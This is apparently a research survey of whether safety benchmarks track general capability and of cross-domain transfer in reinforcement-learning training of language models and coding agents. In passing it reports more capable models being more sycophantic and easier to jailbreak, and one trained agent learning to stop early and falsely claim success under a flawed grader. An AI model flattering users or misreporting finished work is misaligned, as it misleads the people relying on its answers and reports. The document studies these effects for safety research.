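Researchers can use the common factor to test whether a safety benchmark measures anything beyond general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) did this for several dozen models of that time. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety. The study follows earlier advice from Hendrycks and Mazeika, two of its co-authors, to measure a method's effect on capability as well as safety.

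Ren and colleagues gave each model a capability score, using the first principal component of its results on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For chat models, this component captured 70.8% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with higher benchmark scores meaning safer models. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the paper treats correlations below 40% as low.

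| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resists automated jailbreak attempts | −42.8% |
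| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. The table includes QuALITY because researchers used it to study how to supervise models more capable than their supervisors, but it is hard to distinguish from a reading test.

The measures that rose with capability mostly test what a model knows or can work out, rather than how it behaves. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear and somewhat easier to jailbreak (trick into answering requests they should refuse). Ren and colleagues suggest this division between knowledge and conduct, but they warn against relying on it without measuring, since verbal arguments had often failed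 to predict the correlations with capability.

More capable models knew more that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems, with correlations between capability and safety scores of −81% to −88%. This isn't surprising, because the benchmark consists of knowledge questions, and models that know more biology will answer more of the dangerous ones. Hazardous knowledge therefore tends to increase as models improve in general, unless developers remove it or block access to it.

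A skill can look like safety or capability depending on how researchers score it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score combines calibration error with a penalty for uncertainty. If one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%, both are perfectly calibrated, but the uncertainty penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. A developer that used the Brier score as the reward in a calibration environment would therefore also be rewarding accuracy.

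These models are now old, and newer results on conduct are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and found a correlation of −0.16 between capability and safety on measures of misalignment across 40 models. The correlation was −0.45 for the original 21 models and +0.07 for the 19 added later, so a correlation found in one generation of models may not hold in the next.

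By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, found that models that were better at following instructions generally acted more safely, especially among proprietary models. But its safety rate excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so it doesn't show how less capable agents' failures compare in safety.

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in training and policy. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, includes a harm rating on which higher scores are safer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the capability rating but 0.09 lower on the harm rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on the harm rating. *Safety, or Just Capability?* likewise found that correlations between capability and safety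 within developers were near zero on average. It also found large differences between developers whose models were equally capable, which suggests that conduct depends heavily on what each developer chooses to train.

### What correlations leave open

The correlations partly help in choosing which safety-relevant skills to target, because they indicate which ones ordinary training would probably improve anyway. By this standard, calibration and resistance to jailbreaks look like better targets than recognising moral considerations.

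Correlations between released models' benchmark scores can't show how much training on one environment raises general capability. Three developers might spend one, two and three units of compute on mathematics environments, and the same amounts on coding environments. If each unit adds 10 points to the skill it targets and nothing to the other, the three models will score 10, 20 and 30 in both mathematics and coding. The scores will be perfectly correlated even though there was no transfer between the two skills.

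Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on all tasks, so training that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers raise them all because customers want them all. Spillover from a safety environment would be large in the deep world and small in the contingent one. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

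A low correlation is just as hard to interpret. Suppose that training in coding environments makes models more willing to cheat, and that the developers with the most coding environments also train hardest against cheating. The two effects could cancel out, so that more capable models cheat no more than others. A developer that added a coding environment without more training against cheating would still get a model that cheats more.

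Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's results in a domain with its overall capability index. Claude models still do better in software engineering than their overall index would predict, but their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking. It was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The benchmark scores are consistent with at least two explanations: Anthropic's coding training may have begun to carry over to mathematics, or the company may have trained these models on more mathematics.

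## Experiments that train on one domain and test on others

Researchers can study transfer between domains in small open models by training copies of one starting model on different material and giving every copy the same tests. If the other settings are the same, any difference between the copies comes from the material or from chance. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this with its models, for example by retraining them without the coding tasks to see how their mathematics changes.

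Five studies from 2025 and 2026 used this design. Their largest model had 32 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and they mostly report a single training run of each kind. Four found that training on mathematics can improve a model's programming, while the fifth found that it lowered the average programming score. The studies also disagree about whether the model gets better or worse at everything else.

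### Rewards and imitation on the same problems

Huan and colleagues trained three models from Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. The other two were trained to imitate a larger model's solutions, one with long reasoning and one without.

| Test | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, short |
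|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

The copy trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone gained 10.9 points in programming. Both copies trained by imitation scored lower in programming than the model they started from, and lost more than 26 points in following instructions. In science, however, imitating long reasoning worked almost as well as reinforcement learning.

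The paper reports that the reinforcement-learning model averages 60.0 on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics, but the model's four scores average 51.0. The reported 5.1-point lead over imitation is also close to the lead calculated from 51.0. The planning test accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from the starting average of 30.2.

The three copies saw the same problems, but their training differed in other ways. The reinforcement-learning model made about 1.1 million attempts over 140 steps, while the imitation models went through a fixed set of solutions one and a half times. The imitation runs also used a learning rate 50 times higher, so each update could change the weights much more. Both settings are common for their methods, but imitation with smaller updates might have done less damage. The experiment is better evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics can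 improve programming than that imitation must harm it.

### Mathematics, code and knowledge

Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning throughout and varied the subject. They started from a 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's reasoning. One copy practised on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 programming problems, and a third on 40,000 questions from other subjects. All three runs used verifiable rewards of 1 or 0. These are the changes in percentage points on some of the 16 benchmarks:

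| Test | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition problems) | +2.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +4.2 | −4.7 | +1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | +2.8 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | +3.7 | −12.2 | −6.1 |
| BigCodeBench (programs using libraries) | −0.3 | +14.1 | −1.2 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
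| FinBench (finance) | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |

Mathematics training improved scores on most of the programming tests. Code training had little effect on mathematics and an uneven effect on programming. Both kinds of training lowered scores on the finance test and on MedQA, but raised the score on PubMedQA, another medical test, by 2 to 5 points. Knowledge training had the same mixed effect, even though the model's average reward on its training questions rose by 71%. Questions labeled "knowledge" may have little in common, so a model can learn to answer one set without improving on another.

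Overall, the mathematics run gained 3.13 points in-domain and lost 1.81 out-of-domain. Most of the loss comes from the finance test, which has a large weight. If the twelve out-of-domain benchmarks counted equally, the average would be a gain of about 0.5 points. The run harmed one kind of task and slightly improved several others, so the sign of ΔG depends on the weight given to each test.

Hu and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics for longer and tested it every 100 steps. The gap between in-domain and out-of-domain gains grew from 2.1 points at step 100 to 6.2 at step 1,200. They conclude that models generalise less as training goes on. But nearly three-quarters of the gap's growth came from further improvement in mathematics, while the out-of-domain loss grew only from 0.3 to 1.5 points.

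These later runs score around 73% on MATH500, while the starting model scored 84.2% and the original mathematics run scored 87.1% after almost the same number of steps. Either the training or the testing must have changed. The growing loss may still be real, since it appears within one series of tests, but its size is uncertain.

A third mathematics run started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It gained 6.47 points in-domain and 1.41 out-of-domain, both statistically significant. Hu and colleagues count this run as further evidence of weak generalisation because the gap between the two gains was about 5 points, as in their other runs. But the gap is the wrong measure of spillover, because ΔG depends on the out-of-domain change itself, which was positive in this run and negative in the first.

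The effect varied widely between tests. The Llama model rose from 20.1% to 53.5% in medicine and from 55.3% to 66.2% at checking statements against tables, but fell from 56.1% to 39.5% on MBPP, another test of short Python programs. It can't have learned that much medicine from mathematics problems, so it probably learned to give its answers in a form that the grading program could read.

### Domains that need their own data

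In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a wider set of domains to test which skills gain from training elsewhere. They built a collection of tasks called GURU and drew 3,000 examples from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which the model predicts what a program will do without running it. They trained separate copies of the pretrained models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on each domain, again with rewards of 1 or 0.

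Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the model was trained on another domain. Performance on logic, simulation and table tasks improved substantially only when the model was trained on those tasks. The 32-billion-parameter model showed almost the same pattern, though its performance on table tasks also improved modestly after training on other domains.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. The web contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so the model already has these skills and almost any further training makes them more reliable. The web contains far fewer logic grids, so the model still has to learn to solve them. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained.

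Transfer also depended on the difficulty of the test. Training on other domains readily raised scores on easier mathematics and programming tests, such as MATH500 and HumanEval, but raised scores on the AIME competition and LiveCodeBench much less. Scores on the hardest tasks, such as the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, barely improved. If this holds for larger models, a safety environment would mostly strengthen skills the model nearly has already. A hazardous skill that is hard for the model would improve less, unless the environment trained something very close to it.

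Harder training problems can also reduce transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of the smaller model on ordinary mathematics problems and another on harder ones. The copy trained on harder problems scored higher on AIME (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on the HumanEval coding test (73.1% versus 82.3%). The HumanEval gap amounts to only about 15 of 164 problems, but the score also collapsed after about 100 training steps, which makes bad luck on a single test a less likely explanation.

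Cheng and colleagues tested each model every ten steps and kept the version with the best average across all domains. This probably makes transfer look somewhat better than it was, because it favours versions with the strongest transfer and hides any later decline. Their chart also rescales each test separately, so a strong colour can represent a small gain.

They also trained a copy on all six domains together. On individual tests, it usually did as well as the copy trained only on that test's domain, and sometimes better. So adding an environment to a mixture doesn't necessarily weaken the skills learned from the others. Developers normally train on mixtures, so the performance losses in single-domain experiments may not predict what a safety environment would do.

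### Separating the prompts from the reward

All these experiments used verifiable rewards, but many safety goals concern conversation, for which developers need a reward model. The two kinds of training are hard to compare because they usually differ in both prompts and scoring.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the training prompts and the reward separately. They trained copies of the pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and number of updates. Each copy's prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many academic subjects, or ordinary chatbot requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward was either a check of the final answer or a score from a reward model that was not given the correct answer.

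They measured conversational ability with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for response length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
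| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat instead of mathematics made little difference to performance in mathematics and programming. The chat-trained model scored within 0.6 points of the mathematics-trained model on both MATH500 and HumanEval, although only 4.4% of its prompts, or about 220, involved mathematics. That gap is within the variation between runs, since results differed by up to 2.1 points on most tests when Yin and colleagues trained one configuration twice. The mathematics-trained model scored slightly higher on the much harder AIME problems, at 14.3% against 11.7%.

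The choice of reward greatly affected conversational ability. Training with checked answers raised the AlpacaEval score well above the starting model's, but only to 29.9% or 35.1%. More data of this kind may not help much, since General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many prompts with checked answers, reached 30.3%. Using a reward model helped only a little on mathematics prompts, which leave little room for one correct response to be better than another. The large gains came from using a reward model to score responses to open-ended requests.

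These scores depend on the judge. When Yin and colleagues switched the judge from Qwen2-72B-Instruct to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's score fell from 61.2% to 21.9% and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9% to 8.9%. The models' ranking stayed the same, and it was also the same on a second conversation test that adjusted for length and formatting.

Transfer between checkable and open-ended domains is asymmetric. Training on conversation improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did, while training on mathematics achieved less than half of the possible gain in conversation. But some of the mathematics gain from conversation training may have come from fixing a simpler problem in the pretrained model, rather than from learning mathematics.

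Training on 1,000 chat prompts was enough to produce all of the model's gain on HumanEval and about 60% of its gain on MATH500. Its AlpacaEval score was still rising steeply between 3,000 and 5,000 prompts. A model is unlikely to learn much programming from 1,000 miscellaneous requests, but it could learn how to respond to a question.

### How much the starting model explains

The surveys of released models probably got conflicting results because almost any training helps a raw pretrained model answer in the expected format. This could also explain why Huan et al. and Yin et al., who started with raw models, found large gains outside the trained domain, while Hu et al., who started with a model already trained to reason, found a small loss.

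Some of Yin and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, this larger model started with a lower HumanEval score than the smaller one (32.9% against 58.5%), although it is unlikely to have been worse at programming. On MBPP, many of its programs failed only because it had written line breaks as a backslash and the letter n. Correcting this in the grading raised its starting score from 9.8% to 43.1%. Without the correction, training would have appeared to add more than 50 points.

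Training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gives the clearest comparison. Mathematics training had added 24.4 points to the raw Qwen model's HumanEval score, but it added only 1.8 to Llama's, the same as chat training. On MATH500, the gains shrank from about 8 points to between 3 and 4. Chat training still improved conversation more than mathematics training did, raising the AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to 35.1%, compared with 23.3% after mathematics training. Llama and Qwen also differ in their pretraining, so the starting model's ability to follow instructions may not be the only cause of the different results.

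The mathematics gains are harder to attribute to better formatting. Yin and colleagues sorted the raw Qwen model's mistakes on MATH500 and found that only 1.8% of its responses had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training. However, this category included endless repetition and responses that merely restated the problem, so some of the improvement may still come from learning to respond properly.

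A better test gives the same training to a raw model and to an instruction-following version of it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, and the results contradict the simple explanation:

| Training | Test | Raw model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | MATH500 | 56.4 → 50.8 | 69.0 → 72.0 |
| Code | Logic grids | 0.3 → 31.2 | 31.5 → 32.1 |
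| Mathematics problems | Programming average | 67.5 → 60.6 | 72.9 → 65.8 |
| A number game | Programming average | 67.5 → 29.6 | 72.9 → 70.5 |

Code training made the raw model worse at mathematics and the other model better, whereas the raw model should have improved more if raw models gain from almost any training. Li and colleagues found in the responses that code training had made the format of the raw model's answers inconsistent, so the grading program could not extract them. Learning the format of one task can therefore lower or raise a model's score on another without changing its underlying skill.

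The logic grids show the opposite effect. The raw model rose from almost zero to 31.2% after practising only code. The instruction-following model scored 31.5% before any of this training and barely changed, so the raw model had probably learned to present solutions it could already find. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that logic needs its own data. On the larger puzzles they made, three released 7-billion-weight models trained mainly on mathematics and science scored 1% or less, while a model trained on the full GURU collection scored 39.4%.

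The evidence better fits a revised explanation, in which a raw model's scores can rise or fall a lot because its way of answering is not yet settled. An instruction-following model's scores usually move less. Training on the number game, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, lowered the raw model's programming score by 38 points and the instruction-following model's by only 2.

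But ordinary mathematics training lowered both versions' programming scores by about 7 points, so the starting model can't be the only cause. The raw model's loss came entirely from MBPP, which fell from 64.8% to 39.2%, while HumanEval, the other test in the average, rose from 70.1% to 82.0%. Both tests involve writing short Python programs, but in this study the MBPP prompts contained three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts contained none. A model that has just learned its own answer format might well handle the examples badly.

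Two studies trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics and got opposite results on MBPP, a coding benchmark. The model's score fell by 16.6 points in Hu and colleagues' experiment and rose by 5.2 in Yin and colleagues'. The studies used different amounts of training. They also posed the test differently, since the untrained model scored 56.1% in one and 51.4% in the other. A single score is therefore poor evidence that training in one domain helps or harms performance in another.

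### Other tests of mathematics and code

Other groups have measured transfer between mathematics and programming in models larger than most of those above. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, includes two such experiments on a 24-billion-weight model. *ROSS* (AllSpark Team, 2026) is about reusing a model's earlier attempts as training data. Before applying that method, the team trained separate copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on mathematics and on code, and reported how each did in the other subject. The model had already been through its developer's full training.

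| Study | Trained on | Gain in that subject | Gain in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | Mathematics | +30.3 | +15.6 |
| *Magistral* | Code | +20.0 | +17.5 |
| *ROSS* | Mathematics | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| *ROSS* | Code | +2.4 | +1.4 |

The gains differ by a factor of about ten, but in all four runs scores in the other subject rose at least half as much as scores in the trained one. This suggests that transfer is smaller with a strong starting model mainly because every gain is smaller. The comparison is rough because points on different tests aren't equivalent, and gains of one or two points from single runs could be partly luck.

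The proportions describe transfer between two closely related subjects. ΔG is an average over many subjects, most of which would probably gain less. After mathematics training, the AllSpark model's score for following unusual instructions fell from 34.1% to 33.3%.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) is further evidence that transfer isn't confined to raw models. It started from models with 7 and 14 billion weights, from the same family as Hu and colleagues' small reasoner. Training on mathematics alone also improved programming, and later training on code hardly harmed mathematics. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), mathematical accuracy stayed close to its starting level through 4,000 updates of coding practice. But all the models became worse at predicting unseen ordinary text, a side effect that tests of mathematics and code would miss.

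It is less clear whether mathematics helps code more than code helps mathematics. Hu and colleagues thought it does. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found the same when training small models to pick the best of several answers. Training on mathematics answers also improved the models' choice between programs, while training on programs did little for mathematics. The researchers suggest that tests of programs are a less reliable reward, since a faulty program can pass and a good one can fail. However, Mistral's model transferred well in both directions, and Li and colleagues found that mathematics training lowered average programming scores. Which direction works better probably depends more on the quality of the particular tasks than on the subjects.

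### Judged conversations as safety training

A developer who trains a model to give more honest advice, using conversations scored by a reward model, can't safely assume that its mathematics and programming performance will barely change, even if the conversations contain almost none of either. In Yin and colleagues' main experiment, training on chat prompts raised a raw model's MATH500 score by 7.6 points and its HumanEval score by 23.8.

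The Llama run is the better guide because a developer would normally start with a model that can already hold a conversation. In that run, chat training added 14.3 points on AlpacaEval, 3.6 on MATH500 and 1.8 on HumanEval. Some spillover to math and code remained, but much less than in the main experiment.

If the conversations replace mathematics training instead of adding to it, the spillover nearly disappears. All of Yin and colleagues' runs used the same number of prompts and updates, so the mathematics run is an approximate compute-matched baseline for the chat run. Starting from the raw model, chat training gives scores 0.6 points lower than that baseline on both MATH500 and HumanEval, and 31.3 points higher in conversation. By the earlier formula, this is a favourable exchange for any plausible k, provided that the responses the reward model prefers are actually safer.

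AlpacaEval can't establish whether answers are honest, because it measures which ones a judge prefers. Yin and colleagues used a general reward model and gave it no safety task. They suggest that it may have learned to recognise correct answers and good reasoning, which would explain why training on its scores also improved performance in mathematics. None of these five studies tested a reward model that scores only honesty. Such a model might produce less spillover, or it might reward the same careful reasoning.

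The results are less encouraging for developers who want to replace judged conversations with tasks that a program can check. Automatic checks are cheaper and harder to exploit, but in these experiments, training with them missed much of the possible improvement in conversation. A model that learns to admit uncertainty when a program can verify the answer may not do so when giving personal advice, so developers would have to test for this separately.

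The order of training may matter too. Yin and colleagues gave the chat-trained model a second round of training on mathematics with checked answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, although its score on their other test of conversation rose slightly. When the second round used questions from many subjects instead, the AlpacaEval score hardly changed. If a developer teaches conduct through judged conversations and then trains heavily on mathematics, the model may lose some of that conduct, so the developer should test conduct after the last round of training.

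## Experiments with agents on long tasks

To patch a program or run a safety experiment, a model has to read files, run commands, notice what went wrong and try again, sometimes for hours. The single-turn experiments on mathematics and short programs don't show whether gains carry over between such long tasks. Several groups tested this in 2026 by training agents, and most found positive transfer, though usually between tasks that share tools.

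### A trillion-parameter model trained on coding tasks

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has one trillion weights and uses about 32 billion for each token. They used only reinforcement learning, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of these, the model had to make a specific change to a real software project, and in the other 700 it had to produce a specified result in a command-line environment. The model made about 13,800 attempts during training, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

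The reward is the share of requested checks that an attempt passes, but it drops to zero if the attempt breaks anything that already worked. Suppose a task has 12 checks for a new feature and 100 tests of existing behaviour. An attempt that passes 3 of the 12 checks and breaks nothing scores 3/12, or 0.25. An attempt that passes all 12 but fails one of the 100 older tests scores 0.

Partial credit makes hard tasks more useful for training. If the model solves a task 10% of the time and the reward is pass or fail, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight attempts in a group fail, and then the model learns nothing from them. With partial credit, training can still favour the attempts that got furthest.

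Mehta and colleagues tested the model before and after training on six benchmarks that supplied none of the training tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | +4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | +12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | +14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
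| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | +10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | +7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | +20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon tests used agent software that the model had not encountered in training. This software, called a harness, gives the model its tools and instructions and returns the tools' results. Gains under an unfamiliar harness are evidence that the model learned more than the conventions of its training setup.

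Most of the test sets are small. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon means the model completed five projects instead of one, and three of the six intervals include zero. The pooled results are firmer evidence, with an average gain of 7.0 points and an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. But these intervals don't cover variation between training runs, because there was only one run.

Differences in testing also affect the comparison, because the "before" scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are published figures from other organisations. When Mehta and colleagues ran the original model on DeepSWE themselves, it scored 26.5%, not the published 31.0%. The three researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks of this kind and so benefits from evidence that its tasks teach transferable skills.

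All six benchmarks consist mainly of software and command-line work, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer to distant subjects. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3 include security and scientific tasks, but the paper reports no separate scores for those tasks.

### Learning to finish the job

Mehta and colleagues compared the two models' attempts at the same tasks to find out what had changed. When the original model failed a DeepSWE task, it had usually come close. Its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of its failed attempts broke nothing.

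One task listed 20 requirements for a web application. The original model built nearly all of it but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the specification required and passed every test. In another task, the model had to write a program that decompresses files, with no existing tool to check it against. The trained model first wrote a compressor so it could make test files and check whether the decompressor recovered the originals.

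Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned a way of finishing work, since it already had most of the knowledge it needed. The near misses on DeepSWE support this. The evidence is thinner for Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, where the original model solved almost nothing and the paper doesn't report how close it came. The attempts the researchers read came from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they tend to show its habits at their best.

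If this reading is right, it matters for safety training. Teaching a model to patch software may also teach it to keep track of every requirement and test its own work, habits that are just as useful for writing an exploit.

### From office work to software

Two months earlier, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI reported a test of transfer in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web searches. None of these was a software engineering task, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. Its score on office tasks held back from training rose from 10.0% to 27.5%.

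*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model solved 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the original had failed. Since the net gain was only about 42 tasks, the trained model must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If the two models were equally good, a split as uneven as 77 to 35 would occur only about once in 10,000 comparisons. The improvement is therefore probably real for this pair of models, though a second training run might give a different result.

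The cause is much less certain, because the experiment had few controls. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model was trained to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, at the same office tasks. Mehta and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two stages, so some of the Qwen model's new habits may have come from imitating Kimi. The office tasks also included work with terminals and command-line tools, which software agents use constantly.

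The reward directly encouraged persistence. An attempt that met fewer than half of a task's criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making at least six tool calls, using several different tools and ending normally. Some of the improvement may come from trying longer and submitting a finished answer. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a version without this partial reward.

There was also no compute-matched baseline. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare office training with an equal amount of software training.

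Still, some of the model's behaviour changed markedly on the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The share of attempts in which it ran a standard software test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. It also reread less material, and its average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112. The office reward had no term for running software tests, so the testing habit must have come from the imitation stage or from learning that checks lead to better results.

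### Does checking cause success?

Researchers at Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University tested working habits more directly as part of RIVER, their recipe for command-line agents. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for simple habits that predicted whether an agent would succeed. The two strongest predictors were checking the result before finishing, which was associated with success, and repeating similar commands, which was associated with failure.

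They then trained one 8-billion-parameter model with an extra reward for checking and another with a penalty for repetition. As intended, the first model checked more and the second repeated itself less. The repetition penalty noticeably raised the average score on four benchmarks, but the checking reward did not improve it.

An increase in testing is therefore weak evidence that testing caused the Surge AI models to improve, though it may have. A model rewarded for any check can run one that proves nothing. In the Kimi experiment, a test raised the model's score only if it led to better work.

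The other part of RIVER is better grading. Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to inspect about 14,400 automatically generated tasks from a collection called TMax. GPT-5.4 found problems in more than 60% of them, most often a grader that would accept work that didn't solve the task. The researchers kept about 3,500 tasks that passed the inspection and could be solved by a strong model.

Reinforcement learning with the smaller set improved the model's score on one benchmark about twice as much as training with the full collection did (106% more on average), and 30% more on another. Many flawed tasks probably remained, since a second model judged 9 of 15 sampled tasks to be defective even though they were supposedly clean.

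Graders can also hurt transfer. In an early run on a different, unfiltered collection, Yao and colleagues gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. The model's training scores rose, but its results on outside benchmarks fell, apparently because it had learned to stop early and claim success. The same reward improved outside results when the model had first imitated a broader range of work. Partial credit can therefore help or hurt transfer, depending on the graders and on what the model can already do.

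### Debugging practice and security tasks

Yao and colleagues also varied which kinds of task they trained on. They divided the filtered TMax tasks into eight categories and tested each model on about 300 tasks held back from training:

| Reinforcement learning on | Data | Numerical | Security | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 29.2% | 45.5% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
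| Debugging and systems | 47.7% | 57.6% | 46.9% | 49.2% |
| All eight categories | 56.9% | 69.7% | 40.6% | 53.9% |

The model trained only on debugging and systems work improved in every category. On security, it went from solving 7 of 32 tasks to solving 15, while the model trained on security tasks solved 13. With so few tasks, the difference between the two models means little. The rise from 7 to 15 is larger, but is still based on a small sample.

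This result is a warning for anyone who plans to train a model on software repair, because debugging is a large part of that work. It doesn't establish a rise in hazardous capability, since TMax's security category includes defensive tasks, such as repairing a program that validates login tokens, and Yao and colleagues report one score for the whole category. All the tasks also came from the same collection and used the same harness, which makes transfer easier.

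Two other projects, both from groups outside Surge AI, report gains on tasks they did not train on. *KLong* (2026), which trains agents for extremely long tasks, raised the success rate on SEC-bench, a security benchmark, from 5.0% to 7.7%, and the score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.8% to 62.8%. In *CrossEnv* (2026), training on artificial tasks that span several environments raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a planning benchmark from 1.7 to 10.8.

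### When practice made agents worse

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found mostly negative transfer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one text-based environment at a time and tested it on the others. The environments were household chores, online shopping, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and laboratory work. Training on shopping lowered the model's success rate on household chores from 25.8% to 10.8%, and training on chores lowered its success rate on shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%. Each figure is an average of three training runs, so these results are more reliable than most of those above.

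The later training may have reduced the model's shopping performance by erasing a skill it had only just learned, since it could hardly shop until Liu and colleagues gave it 20 steps of practice. But its performance on household chores also fell, and it had no such recent training in those. In a second series of experiments, the model first imitated examples of chores, shopping and laboratory work. All twelve transfers between environments were still negative, although the losses in chores and shopping were generally smaller than before.

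The environments that did the least damage tended to show the model more information and require longer plans. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of more information by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model saw. With this change, the shopping-trained model succeeded at 17.8% of household chores instead of 10.8%, but was still below its starting level.

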